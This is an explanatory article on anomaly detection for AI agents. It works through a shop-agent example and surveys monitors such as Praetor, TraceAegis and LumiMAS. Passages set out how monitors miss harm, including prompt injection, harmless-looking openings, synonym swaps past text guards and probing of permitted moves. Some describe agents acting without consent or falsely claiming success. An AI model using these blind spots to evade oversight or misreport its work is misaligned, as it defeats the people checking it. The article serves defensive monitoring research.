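# Anomaly detection for AI agent actions using reference and baseline behaviour data

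## What does it mean for an agent's action to be anomalous?

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for observations that depart from a normal pattern. Banks use it to spot stolen credit cards, and security researchers have used it since the 1980s to look for intruders in computer systems. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI agents. An agent is an AI system, today usually built on a large language model (LLM), that pursues a task by taking actions and reading the results. An action is one step, which for most current agents is a tool call. In a tool call, the agent sends a request to an outside program, such as a customer database, with the details (the "arguments") the program needs. In older experiments, an action may be a move in a simulated environment.

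Agents' logs mostly record ordinary work, so a program could learn what that work looks like and raise an alert about everything else. Whether the alerts are worth reading depends on what counts as ordinary and how often harmful actions fall outside it.

### One run of a customer-service agent

Our example is an invented online shop whose customers chat with an agent. Its tools and rules follow a published set of simulated tasks for testing agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives its retail agent six tools that read the shop's database and seven that change it. The rules come from an earlier version, *τ-bench* (2024). The agent must first identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, and it may help only one customer per conversation. Before it changes anything, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes from the customer.

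A customer writes that she wants to return a desk lamp. The agent makes three tool calls:

| Call | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find customer by email | her email address | customer 4417 |
| 2 | Look up order | order 9052 | one desk lamp, $38, delivered |
| 3 | Return items | order 9052, desk lamp, refund to original card | return accepted |

Between the second and third calls, the agent describes the return to the customer, and she says yes. Barres and colleagues also count messages like these as actions and include them in their log. A simpler log might contain only the three calls.

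A run is the ordered record of one task attempt, including the agent's actions and their results. (Papers also call it a trajectory, trace or session.) The columns of the table are close to what a real log would contain. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared published logging systems in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that they commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind an action. The lamp log would therefore show that the agent issued a refund, but quite possibly not why, or whether the shop allowed it to.

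### From a log to an alert

A policy is the rule, usually the model itself, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, once a customer has confirmed a return, the policy of the shop's agent might give a 90% probability to calling the return tool, 9% to handing the conversation to a human, and 1% to changing the customer's default address. (*τ-bench* also uses "policy" to mean the shop's written rules.)

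The shop can estimate such numbers from a baseline log, which is a set of recorded runs assumed to show normal behaviour. The log may still include harm that nobody noticed. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) calls this contamination, and points out that the more of it there is, the more it distorts the learned boundary of the normal. A trusted run is a run in the baseline log that somebody has checked and found to have a good outcome.

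Such comparisons can include a trusted policy or a random policy. A trusted policy is one that people have judged acceptable and use as the standard for judging another. For the shop, it might be last year's version of the agent. A random policy picks actions by chance, regardless of the task. With thirteen tools, it would call the return tool about 8% of the time, whether or not the customer had anything to return.

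Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a data point to which the law of normal behaviour gives a probability at or below some threshold. In practice it is convenient to turn this upside down, so that high scores mean strange behaviour. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability:

score of an action = −log p(action | everything before it in the run)

Using natural logarithms, the return call above scores 0.1, the handover to a human 2.4 and the address change 4.6. Probabilities multiply along a run, so their logarithms add, and the sum over all the steps is a score for the whole run. (Long runs get higher sums for that reason alone, which a designer has to correct for.)

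A monitor is a program or model that scores actions or runs, by this method or another, and raises an alert when a score exceeds a threshold. If the shop sets the threshold for single actions at 4, only the address change raises an alert. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), the monitor scores each run after it has finished, and an alert sends the run to a human analyst. *TrajAD* (2026) instead describes a monitor that halts the agent before its next step. Halting the agent mid-run can prevent harm, but the decision is based on less evidence.

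An address change is not strange in itself, since customers often move house. It is improbable only at that point in that conversation, which makes it what Ruff and colleagues call a contextual anomaly. They also describe group anomalies, which are sets of individually normal items that are anomalous together. If the agent looks up forty customers in a row, each lookup is an ordinary call, and a monitor that scores calls in isolation would not flag any of them.

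*Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) uses finer categories for anomalies in sequences, taken from the security researchers Maxion and Tan. The shop's agent might call a tool that never occurs in the baseline log, call familiar tools in an order that never occurs there, or call them in an order that occurs there only rarely. The shop can find the first two by checking a list of the tools and orders already in the log. For the third, someone has to decide how rare an order must be to count as anomalous.

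### Scoring the monitor

Suppose the shop checks 1,000 runs by hand, finds that 100 of them did some harm, and compares this with the monitor's alerts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of good runs that the monitor flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
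- **Precision** is the share of alerts that concern bad runs: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- **Base rate** is the share of all runs that are bad: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

It is easy to mix up the false-positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. The first is 5% here and the second is 36%. They differ because the first divides by all the good runs and the second by all the alerts. Abbasi and colleagues give the formula that connects the four numbers:

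precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With the shop's figures, precision is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), which is 0.64 again. The formula includes the base rate, so precision falls when bad runs are rarer, even if the monitor has not changed.

All of this holds for one threshold. A lower threshold would catch more bad runs but also flag more good ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

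The table only bounds the AUROC. The 100 bad runs and 900 good runs form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. In 80 × 855 = 68,400 of these, the monitor flagged only the bad run, so the bad run must have scored higher. In 20 × 45 = 900, it flagged only the good run, so the good run must have scored higher. In the remaining pairs, both runs are on the same side of the threshold, and the table doesn't show which scored higher. The AUROC is therefore between 0.76 and 0.99. Because this range is so wide, recall and false-positive rate at a single threshold are a poor basis for comparing two monitors.

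### Unusual and harmful

The counts above assume that a person has checked which runs were bad. A monitor built from a baseline log doesn't have that information. It measures how improbable a run is, and both probable and improbable runs can be harmful or harmless, which gives four combinations. *Survey on Incremental Approaches for Network Anomaly Detection* (Bhuyan, Bhattacharyya and Kalita, 2012) lists the same four for computer intrusions, crediting earlier work by Kumar and Spafford. In the shop, they might look like this.

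*Usual and harmless.* The agent returns the lamp after the customer confirms.

An action can be unusual but harmless. For example, a school returns thirty lamps with the same faulty switch. The agent has never handled a return that large, but it handles this one correctly.

An agent's action can be both unusual and harmful. For example, someone might plant an instruction in a product description, and an agent that reads it might start looking up other customers and passing on their addresses. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection.

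An action can look usual and still be harmful. For example, a customer asks how a return would work, and the agent files one without waiting for a yes. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) summarises the retail tools as allowing only one return or exchange per delivered order, so a customer who would have preferred an exchange can no longer get one.

In a log of tool calls alone, this last run is identical to the good lamp run. Adding messages to the log would show that the customer never confirmed, so a richer log can make some harmful actions look unusual. Others would still look normal in a complete log. For example, a thief who has broken into a customer's email account can ask the agent to redirect a pending order and confirm when asked, leaving a log that looks just like one from a customer who has moved house.

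Bhuyan and colleagues attribute false alerts to unusual but harmless runs, and missed detections to harmful runs that look usual. Even a monitor that knew the exact probability of every run would make both kinds of error. Real monitors make further mistakes because they only estimate those probabilities. More baseline data should reduce the estimation mistakes, but it cannot remove the mismatch between unusual and harmful.

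The computer scientist Dorothy Denning founded much of this field in 1987 on the assumption that "exploitation of a system's vulnerabilities involves abnormal use". Gates and Taylor accept that this may have been right for intrusions into a single machine in 1987, but argue that it fails in modern networks, where normal traffic varies so much that attackers can hide in it. They add that researchers had also implicitly adopted the reverse assumption, that abnormal activity is probably an attack. Neither assumption follows from the other. Their argument is twenty years old and concerns network traffic. A shop agent with thirteen tools has a much smaller range of behaviour than a campus network, which should make unusual actions easier to detect. However, a fraudulent refund would go through the same refund tool as a legitimate one, so it may not look unusual.

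Many methods that learn only from normal data, including some of the best known, as Ruff and colleagues note, implicitly assume that anomalies are equally likely to occur anywhere in the space of possible data. Harmful agent runs are unlikely to be spread so evenly. They probably cluster around the tools that move money and personal details, which good runs also use.

Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on who is judging. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military site might treat as malicious and a university as normal. CERIAS's *Intrusion Classification*, a 1999 web page from Purdue University, likewise defines every intrusion relative to a security policy. A $400 refund without a manager's approval could be a breach in one shop and routine in another, even if the logs were identical.

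The value of a baseline monitor therefore depends on how much more unusual harmful runs are than good ones, which can't be learned from the baseline log. The shop can use its log to set a threshold that only 5% of good runs exceed, which keeps the false-positive rate at about 5% as long as new runs resemble the old ones. But recall, the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, has to be measured on runs known to be harmful, and the log isn't supposed to contain any. If harmful runs are no more unusual than good ones, the monitor will flag only 5% of them too, and its AUROC will be 0.5.

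### Three ways to get a monitor

The first way is to learn only normal behaviour, as in the examples so far. This requires a baseline log but no examples of harm, which are scarce. It can also flag an attack that nobody has thought of, provided the attack looks odd.

Alternatively, a developer can collect runs that people have labelled good or bad and train a classifier to distinguish them. Abbasi and colleagues did this with AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs, 5,536 of them attacked. Such a classifier is trained to detect harm, so it need not flag a harmless oddity like the thirty lamps. But it learns the kinds of harm in its training data and may miss others. Ruff and colleagues point out that anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, so a set of labelled anomalies rarely represents all of them.

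The developer can also ask a language model to judge the run. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, gives an LLM the customer's request and every step so far, and the LLM judges whether the newest step serves an aim the customer never asked for. The monitor flags the run if it flags any step. This method needs no baseline log or labelled runs from the shop. It also checks whether the action fits the request, which is more closely related to harm than rarity is. However, every check requires another model call. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports a delay of 556 to 734 milliseconds for LLM judges, against 32 for its own small trained model. Half a second hardly matters in a review after the run, but the delays add up when each action has to wait for a check.

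Real systems mix these approaches. *TrajAD* trains a language model on labelled runs, so it needs labels for training and an LLM at detection time, as *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes. Other systems apply hand-written rules before a learned monitor. Such rules, for example a ban on looking up two customers in one conversation, need no training data.

### Two meanings of "negatives"

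Papers on anomaly detection use the word "negative" inconsistently. In machine learning, negatives are the examples a classifier learns to tell apart from its target class, so their meaning depends on the target. Abbasi and colleagues are looking for attacks, so their negatives are harmless runs. These include 1,500 "hard negatives" that look like harmful runs, which could more plainly be called hard harmless cases. The thirty returned lamps would be one. *TrajAD* uses the word the opposite way. It damages correct runs and calls the results "negative samples", so its negatives are the anomalous runs. Ruff and colleagues similarly label normal examples +1 and anomalous ones −1.

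A reader who misses this can misread advice to "add more hard negatives", which may mean adding subtler attacks or innocent runs that look suspicious. Proposals to use a random policy's runs as negatives make sense when the target is normal behaviour, but if the target is harm, this would label those runs harmless in the training data, including any in which the random policy refunded the wrong customer.

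## How do monitors turn logs of tool calls into a picture of normal behaviour?

To score a new run, a monitor needs a compact description of the runs in its baseline log. Most designs borrow the form of this description from computer security. A program makes a system call when it asks the operating system to do something, such as open a file. In 1996, Forrest and colleagues showed that short sequences of system calls characterise a Unix program's normal behaviour, and that departures from them can reveal an attack. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) builds on this work to monitor language-model agents, using tool calls in place of system calls.

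Dang also points out that monitors of system calls looked only at the sequence of calls, while the arguments of tool calls vary a lot between runs. A monitor that looks only at the sequence can't distinguish a $38 refund from a $3,800 refund, because both go through the same tool in the same order.

### Ten runs by hand

The simplest description of order is a count of how often each tool follows each other tool. Suppose that the shop's agent had only four tools, and that its baseline log contained ten runs:

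- In five runs, the agent finds the customer, looks up an order and accepts a return.
- In two runs, it finds the customer, looks up two orders and accepts a return.
- In two runs, it finds the customer, looks up an order and stops.
- In one run, it finds the customer and changes the address.

The agent looks up an order eleven times in these runs. Seven of the lookups lead to a return, two to another lookup and two to the end of the run. The estimated probability of a return after a lookup is therefore 7/11, or 64%.

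The lamp return from the previous section has four transitions, counting the start and end of the run. Their probabilities are 10/10, 9/10, 7/11 and 7/7. Their negative logarithms are 0, 0.11, 0.45 and 0, which add up to a score of 0.56 for the run.

Now a customer returns a lamp and then mentions that she has moved, so the agent also changes her address. The log has no address change after a return, so the estimated probability of that transition is 0 out of 7. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the whole run gets an infinite score, however ordinary its other steps are.

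That would make sense if ten runs showed everything the agent might legitimately do, which they obviously don't. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant *a* to every count, including the zeros:

p(next step | current step) = (times the next step followed the current one + *a*) / (times the current step occurred + *a* × number of possible next steps)

Here there are five possible next steps: the four tools and the end of the run. The new run then scores as follows:

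| Transition | Count in log | Score, no smoothing | Score, *a* = 0.1 | Score, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start → find customer | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Find customer → look up order | 9 of 10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Look up order → return items | 7 of 11 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Return items → change address | 0 of 7 | infinite | 4.32 | 2.48 |
| Change address → end | 1 of 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
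| Whole run | | infinite | 5.29 | 4.99 |

With *a* = 0.1, the unseen transition accounts for 82% of the score. The ordinary lamp return scores 0.72 with the same smoothing, so a threshold of 3 would separate the two runs. With *a* = 1, the unseen transition still accounts for half the score, but the lamp return's score rises to 1.81 and the gap narrows. Choosing *a* means guessing how often legitimate runs do something new, because the counts alone don't determine the right value. The shop could test its guess on good runs that it had kept out of the counts.

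More data makes an unseen transition more suspicious. If the log held 700 returns and none led to an address change, that step would score 8.9 with *a* = 0.1, instead of 4.32.

But the counts give every unseen step after a return the same score. After finishing the return, the agent might search for a second customer, which the shop's rules forbid. This breach scores 4.32, the same as the harmless address change.

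### An automaton that blocks what is new

Dang's monitor, Praetor, does no smoothing. If a transition is missing from the baseline log, Praetor blocks the call before the tool runs and sends the agent an error message.

Praetor's log has one line per tool call, with the tool's name, its arguments, a session identifier and the time. From these lines it builds an automaton, which is a map of states and the permitted moves between them. A state consists of the current tool and up to three tools before it, so a lookup at the start of a run and a lookup after a return are different states. Praetor permits a move if it occurred in the log, and deletes states with fewer than three recorded onward moves as too rare to rely on. (Taken literally, that rule would also delete the last call of a run, since nothing follows it, so the working program presumably treats endings differently.)

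Each permitted move also has guards on the arguments:

- For a number, Praetor accepts the range in the log, widened by 5% at each end. If the shop's refunds ran from $12 to $240, it would accept $11.40 to $252. It would block the school's $1,140 refund for thirty lamps.
- For an argument with a fixed set of options, it accepts only options that occur in the log.
- For free text, a small language model converts each string into 384 numbers, so that strings with similar meanings lie close together. Praetor accepts a new string if it is about as close to the average of the logged strings as they are themselves.
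- For sensitive text such as file paths, it requires an exact match with a logged value. This wouldn't help with the shop's order numbers, which are new in almost every run.

Dang trained Praetor on 400 runs from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks, and kept 100 more to measure false alarms. The attacks came from a different collection, Agent Security Bench, with 1,000 attempts for each of five attack types in each setting. Across three settings with predictable work (customer service, operating-system automation and database administration), 79% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. That fell to 12.8% with Aegis, an existing firewall that checks each call separately, and to 2.2% with Praetor. Praetor also caused 2 of the 100 harmless tasks to fail by blocking a call they needed. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from 0.2% to 7%. Each check took about 2 milliseconds.

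Agents with less predictable work were harder to protect. Attack success rose to 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent, because their runs vary more and the automaton has to permit more behaviour.

The mismatch between the two collections probably makes these results look better than they are. In the customer-service setting, 42% of the attempts at multi-step data theft failed because the tool they needed never occurred in the baseline log. A plain list of allowed tools would have stopped those. The other 58% used a familiar tool at an unfamiliar point, which the automaton can detect but such a list can't. Dang also reports that none of 200 attacks with a harmless three-step opening succeeded in the predictable settings, but acknowledges that their final step was missing from the automaton by design, so this result is closer to a demonstration than a test.

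The number of earlier tools included in each state affects both how many attacks succeed and how many good tasks fail. Attacks with harmless openings always succeeded when states included one earlier tool, succeeded 45% of the time with two, and never succeeded with three. With four or five, many legitimate states became so rare that Praetor deleted them, and the share of good tasks that failed rose from 2.0% to 3.2% and 7.1%. Increasing the baseline data from 500 runs to 5,000 cut failures among good tasks to 0.2%, while attack success in the predictable settings stayed low, at 2.6%.

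Much of the protection comes from the argument guards. Without the free-text guard, the success rate of one attack type, tool poisoning, rose from 3.0% to 18.5%. A defender can't count on the automaton staying secret, since a simulated attacker who could send 100 test calls per state discovered 88% of the permitted moves. When Dang replaced words in attack strings with synonyms, 18% of 500 variants got past the free-text guard. Exact matching cut this to 0.4%, but that result assumes someone has listed every sensitive argument and kept the list up to date.

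Some harmful runs would pass even with perfect guards. Suppose a few runs in the shop's log contain five lookups in a row. The automaton then has a state, "lookup after three lookups", that leads back to itself, so an agent could look up forty customers and still pass the check on call order. Dang describes the same problem with an agent that reads a hundred support tickets, and recommends a separate limit on repetition.

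Praetor also depends on a clean baseline, because an attack that occurs while the shop records its log becomes a permitted path. Dang therefore advises recording the runs in an isolated test environment with prepared requests. Dang calls such runs verified when they contain no input from an attacker. This is a weaker standard than the one for a trusted run, because an agent can file a return without the customer's approval even when no attacker is involved.

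### Splitting runs into units

Praetor treats the same calls in a different order as a different path, even when the order doesn't matter. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that cuts runs into smaller pieces to try to avoid this.

TraceAegis uses logs from a gateway, which relays calls between the agent and its tools. The log records each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. Wang and colleagues distinguish this interception at a boundary from logging by code inside the agent's own software. Interception is convenient for a company that can't see the agent's prompt or reasoning, perhaps because another firm supplies the agent. But a log of tool calls alone, such as the shop's gateway log, would not show whether a customer had confirmed a return.

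One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up keywords for the symptoms, analyses the patient's description and then calls one tool for each department the patient needs. For example, a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call those two tools in either order.

TraceAegis learns from good runs in two stages. It first gives each tool a level based on how early it occurs across the runs, and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. This lets it split a patient's run into two units, one that ends in orthopaedics and one that ends in psychiatry. A language model then compares the logged examples of each unit and writes a rule for when it applies. For example, if one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain were both sent to orthopaedics, the rule would be that either symptom can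 lead there.

TraceAegis raises an alert if a new run contains a unit that never occurred in the log. If all the units are familiar, it checks the conditions in the rules and raises an alert if, for example, a patient with foot pain was sent to the ear, nose and throat department. In the shop example, a log that included both returns and address changes after lookups should yield two familiar units, so a run that did both would no longer look strange.

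Liu and colleagues tested this on the hospital agent and on one that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 good runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half had a familiar order but content that didn't fit, such as the wrong department.

They also gave the same task to language models without the learned rules, which shows how much the baseline adds:

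| Agent and language model | Recall, model alone | Recall, TraceAegis | Precision, model alone | Precision, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 96% | 94% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 95% | 93% |

Recall rose in every row, but the effect on false alarms was mixed. The published scores are consistent with a test of 300 good and 300 abnormal runs per agent. If that was the test size, GPT-OSS-120B alone flagged about 6 of the 300 good hospital runs, and TraceAegis with the same model flagged about 23. With DeepSeek-V3, adding TraceAegis reduced the number from about 15 to about 10.

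With GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis caught 149 of the 150 hospital runs that had a familiar order of tool calls but wrong content. It caught only 142 of the 150 with an unfamiliar order, even though these might seem easier to detect. The splitting may have hidden some of them, since a run with an unfamiliar order can still consist of familiar units.

A badly written description of normal behaviour can make detection worse than having no description. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write rules from whole runs instead of splitting them first, recall on the hospital agent fell to 58% and precision to 44%, well below the model's results without any rules. In one example, the model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one confused rule and left out the oncology step.

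Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis inside a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. An internal team attacked the agent, in one case by hiding instructions in a configuration file so that the agent wrote its report before it had finished testing. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 runs with disturbed sequences of actions. The reported accuracy of 94.3% is a recall figure, because all 140 runs were abnormal, and it does not measure false alarms.

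### Reconstructing normal runs

Both of these monitors produce a map of permitted moves or a list of rules that a person can read. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network that represents normal behaviour in its parameters, which are hard for a person to read. It monitors applications in which several agents work together.

LumiMAS logs every call to a tool or a language model, and when the application and each agent start and finish. It keeps the text that the models produce, along with measurements such as duration and the number of tool calls and tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

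The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a short list of numbers, then tries to rebuild the input from them. The compression loses information, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training data. Solomon and colleagues trained it only on good runs, so it should rebuild a normal run well and an abnormal run badly. The size of the error is the anomaly score. One autoencoder processes the measurements, another processes the text, and a third combines their compressed versions. *TrajAD* also trains on deliberately damaged runs.

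An error above a threshold raises an alert. Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on 200 further runs per application, half of them failures. A team with no recorded failures couldn't choose a threshold this way. A threshold tuned on data with so many failures probably also allows more false alarms than a team would want in practice.

They recorded over 2,000 good runs for each of seven applications and tested on 200 runs per application, again half of them failures. The table compares the combined version with an LLM judge based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current judge would probably do better.

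| Cause of failure | LumiMAS recall | LumiMAS false-positive rate | LLM judge recall | LLM judge false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious instructions from the user | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False information in the agents' database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

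The results vary so much because some failures change the run more than others. The malicious web page led an agent to follow link after link, which made the run clearly abnormal. LogBERT, a general method that learns the order of events in a log, did equally well on this attack, with 97% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. False information in the database doesn't disrupt the run in this way, because the agents can follow their usual steps and still reach a wrong answer. In that case, the combined monitor flagged slightly more good runs than bad ones. The autoencoder for text did better alone, with 71% recall and a 28% false-positive rate, presumably because the false information appeared in what the agents wrote.

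LumiMAS takes 0.06 seconds on average to make a decision, compared with 8.4 seconds for the quickest LLM-based approach. This speed makes it practical to run LumiMAS on everything and pass only the alerts to a slower model. Solomon and colleagues tried this with a language model that sorts alerts by cause and can dismiss them as harmless, which reduced the false-positive rate by about 60% on average.

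### What companies offer

Many companies will probably want to buy a monitor rather than build one. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of AI agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature system for governing them. Some commercial monitors learn a baseline. The software company Boomi says in its product guide, *Detecting anomalies*, that its monitor computes a normal range for each agent from the last 30 days of activity. The monitor covers agents built on Amazon's Bedrock service as well as Boomi's own. A moving window like this adapts when an agent's work changes, but it would also come to treat a persistent fault as normal after a month.

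Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is harder to classify. Like LumiMAS, it uses statistical models that need little compute to scan all sessions for outliers, then a language model to examine the outliers in depth. Google unveiled it at its Cloud Next 26 conference (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*), and it was in private preview by September 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*).

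Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists what the product looks for: tool misuse, abuse of privileges, failures that spread through a system, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of resources. These categories are the same for every customer, and all but the last come from a list of agent risks published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The overview doesn't explain what the statistical models compare a session with, so it's unclear whether they learn a separate baseline for each agent. Either way, the statistical models first flag unusual sessions, and the language model then judges those sessions using the fixed categories. It never examines a harmful session that looks ordinary to the statistical models.

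Fixed categories can't capture what a particular business considers normal. Pogorelec gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until the agent has listed the whole catalogue. The agent makes no errors and breaks no explicit policy, and whether this is a concern depends on who is asking and why. Google plans to let customers describe their own anomalies in plain language, combine these descriptions with strict rules and test them on past sessions. Customers would then write down what they consider normal by hand and check it against the logs.

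Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, reports Google's test results for a new detector of wasteful token use. Google simulated reviews of legal documents in which some sessions were routine, some were demanding but legitimate, and some deliberately ran up the bill. Adding the detector raised the share of wasteful sessions caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on the demanding sessions. Those are hard to distinguish from waste because a lawyer reviewing many contracts also uses a lot of tokens. The detector runs about two minutes behind the conversation, so it can limit waste but not prevent it.

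## What does a monitor built only from successful runs catch?

Solomon and colleagues needed recorded failures to choose the threshold for LumiMAS. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, describe a monitor that needs none, because trusted runs supply both its description of normal behaviour and its threshold. The monitors in the previous section use what an agent did or wrote, but this one uses the agent's activations, which are the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text.

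The monitor is meant to catch silent failures, in which the agent doesn't complete the task but no error or crash reveals this. In one airline run, the agent looked up the customer's details and then politely handed the conversation to a human without making the change the task required. Naagarajan and Streif call this an omission, because the agent could still have reached the goal when it stopped. They call a failure a harmful action if one of the agent's steps made the goal unreachable. This definition of harm is narrow and would exclude passing on a customer's address, because doing so doesn't change the database.

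### Distance from a trusted reference

Just before each action, the monitor records the activations in the model's last layer. For the main agent in the experiment, that means 4,096 numbers per step. The agent computes them anyway, so recording them requires no extra call to a model.

The monitor then takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each number over all the steps in the trusted runs. A new step with activations *h* gets this score:

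score of a step = √(average of ((*h* − μ) / σ)² over all the numbers)

Suppose that the shop's agent had only two activations, and that four trusted steps gave the pairs (6, 1.5), (6, 2.5), (14, 1.5) and (14, 2.5). The first number has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The second has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each trusted step is one standard deviation from the mean on both numbers, so each scores exactly 1. Now the agent attempts a return but gives up:

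| Step | Activations | Standard deviations from the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find customer | (12, 2) | (0.5, 0) | 0.35 |
| Look up order | (6, 2) | (−1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Hand over to a human | (10, 4) | (0, 4) | 2.83 |

The handover is only 2 units from the mean, while the trusted steps are about 4 units away, so without the division by σ it would look more normal than any of them. Dividing by σ gives it the highest score because the second number hardly varies in trusted runs. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same distance to detect misbehaviour such as backdoors, and reports that the clearest anomalies appear in the numbers that normally vary little.

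A run gets the score of its worst step, here 2.83. Naagarajan and Streif chose this rule in advance, and it was the best or joint best of four rules on only 3 of 13 datasets. On one set of maths problems, averaging the three highest step scores would have raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.85.

The shop sets the threshold by deciding what share of good runs it is willing to flag. If it accepts 10%, the threshold is the 90% quantile of the trusted runs' scores, the value that 90% of them do not exceed. Suppose 18 of its 20 trusted runs score 1.6 or less and the other two score 1.8 and 2.1. The threshold is then 1.6, and the monitor flags the run with the handover. With so few trusted runs, one or two odd ones can move the threshold a lot.

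### Results on 660 runs

Naagarajan and Streif tested the monitor on SILENT-Bench, their collection of airline and retail tasks from *τ-bench*. The agent was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and another open model played the customers. A run counted as successful if it left the database in the right state. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded, and these served as the trusted runs. The monitor scored each trusted run against a reference that excluded it, since including it would have made the run look too normal.

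They compared the activation score with several alternatives:

| Score | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of activations from trusted runs | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Distance of text from trusted runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

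The 0.787 is uncertain because there were only 64 successes, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.708 to 0.857. Detectors of repeated calls and unusual tool sequences, like some in the previous section, reached at most 0.670. An agent can stop early without repeating anything, and most of the failed runs contained no repetition.

The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, classified 99% of the runs as failures from their transcripts. Naagarajan and Streif therefore ranked the runs by the probability it assigned to failure, but this probability was slightly higher for successful runs than for failed ones. The transcripts may not show whether a run succeeded. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a polite handover can end either a successful run or a failed one.

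Stronger judges did little better on similar tasks. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges on *τ²-Bench*, using five prompts. The judges had to identify runs in which the agent claimed success but the database showed otherwise. No combination of model and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when the judge received a full specification of the task. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

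The text score converts the agent's messages into numbers that capture their meaning, much as Praetor does with free-text arguments, and measures their distance from the trusted average. Its performance depended heavily on which model played the customer. It reached 0.805 in an earlier set of 165 runs with GPT-4o as the customer, but fell to 0.547 with an open model, while the activation score rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The drop in the text score is large, though the two sets contained only 21 and 13 successes. Because the text score covers only the agent's own messages, changing the customer model presumably changed how the agent wrote.

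Failed runs in the baseline also barely affected the activation score's performance. Naagarajan and Streif added them to the trusted set until 30% of it was failed runs. The activation score's AUROC went from 0.842 to 0.849, whereas the text score's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so they hardly shift the average activations. The text score uses one average per run, including the message in which the agent gave up.

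### Why cruder scores belong in the comparison

Counting steps requires no baseline log or access to the model, yet it did nearly as well as the activation score on the airline tasks. Activations did much better on the retail tasks, but that result depends on only 18 successful runs. A company that saw only the activation score's 0.787 might record activations when a step counter would have been enough.

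Length also affects the activation score. A run's score comes from its worst step, and a longer run has more chances to contain a high-scoring one, even if nothing is wrong. To remove this effect, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line that predicts each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, losing more than a third of its advantage over guessing. The tests they planned in advance compared activations with transcript length and with text, but not with step count, the strongest of the simple baselines.

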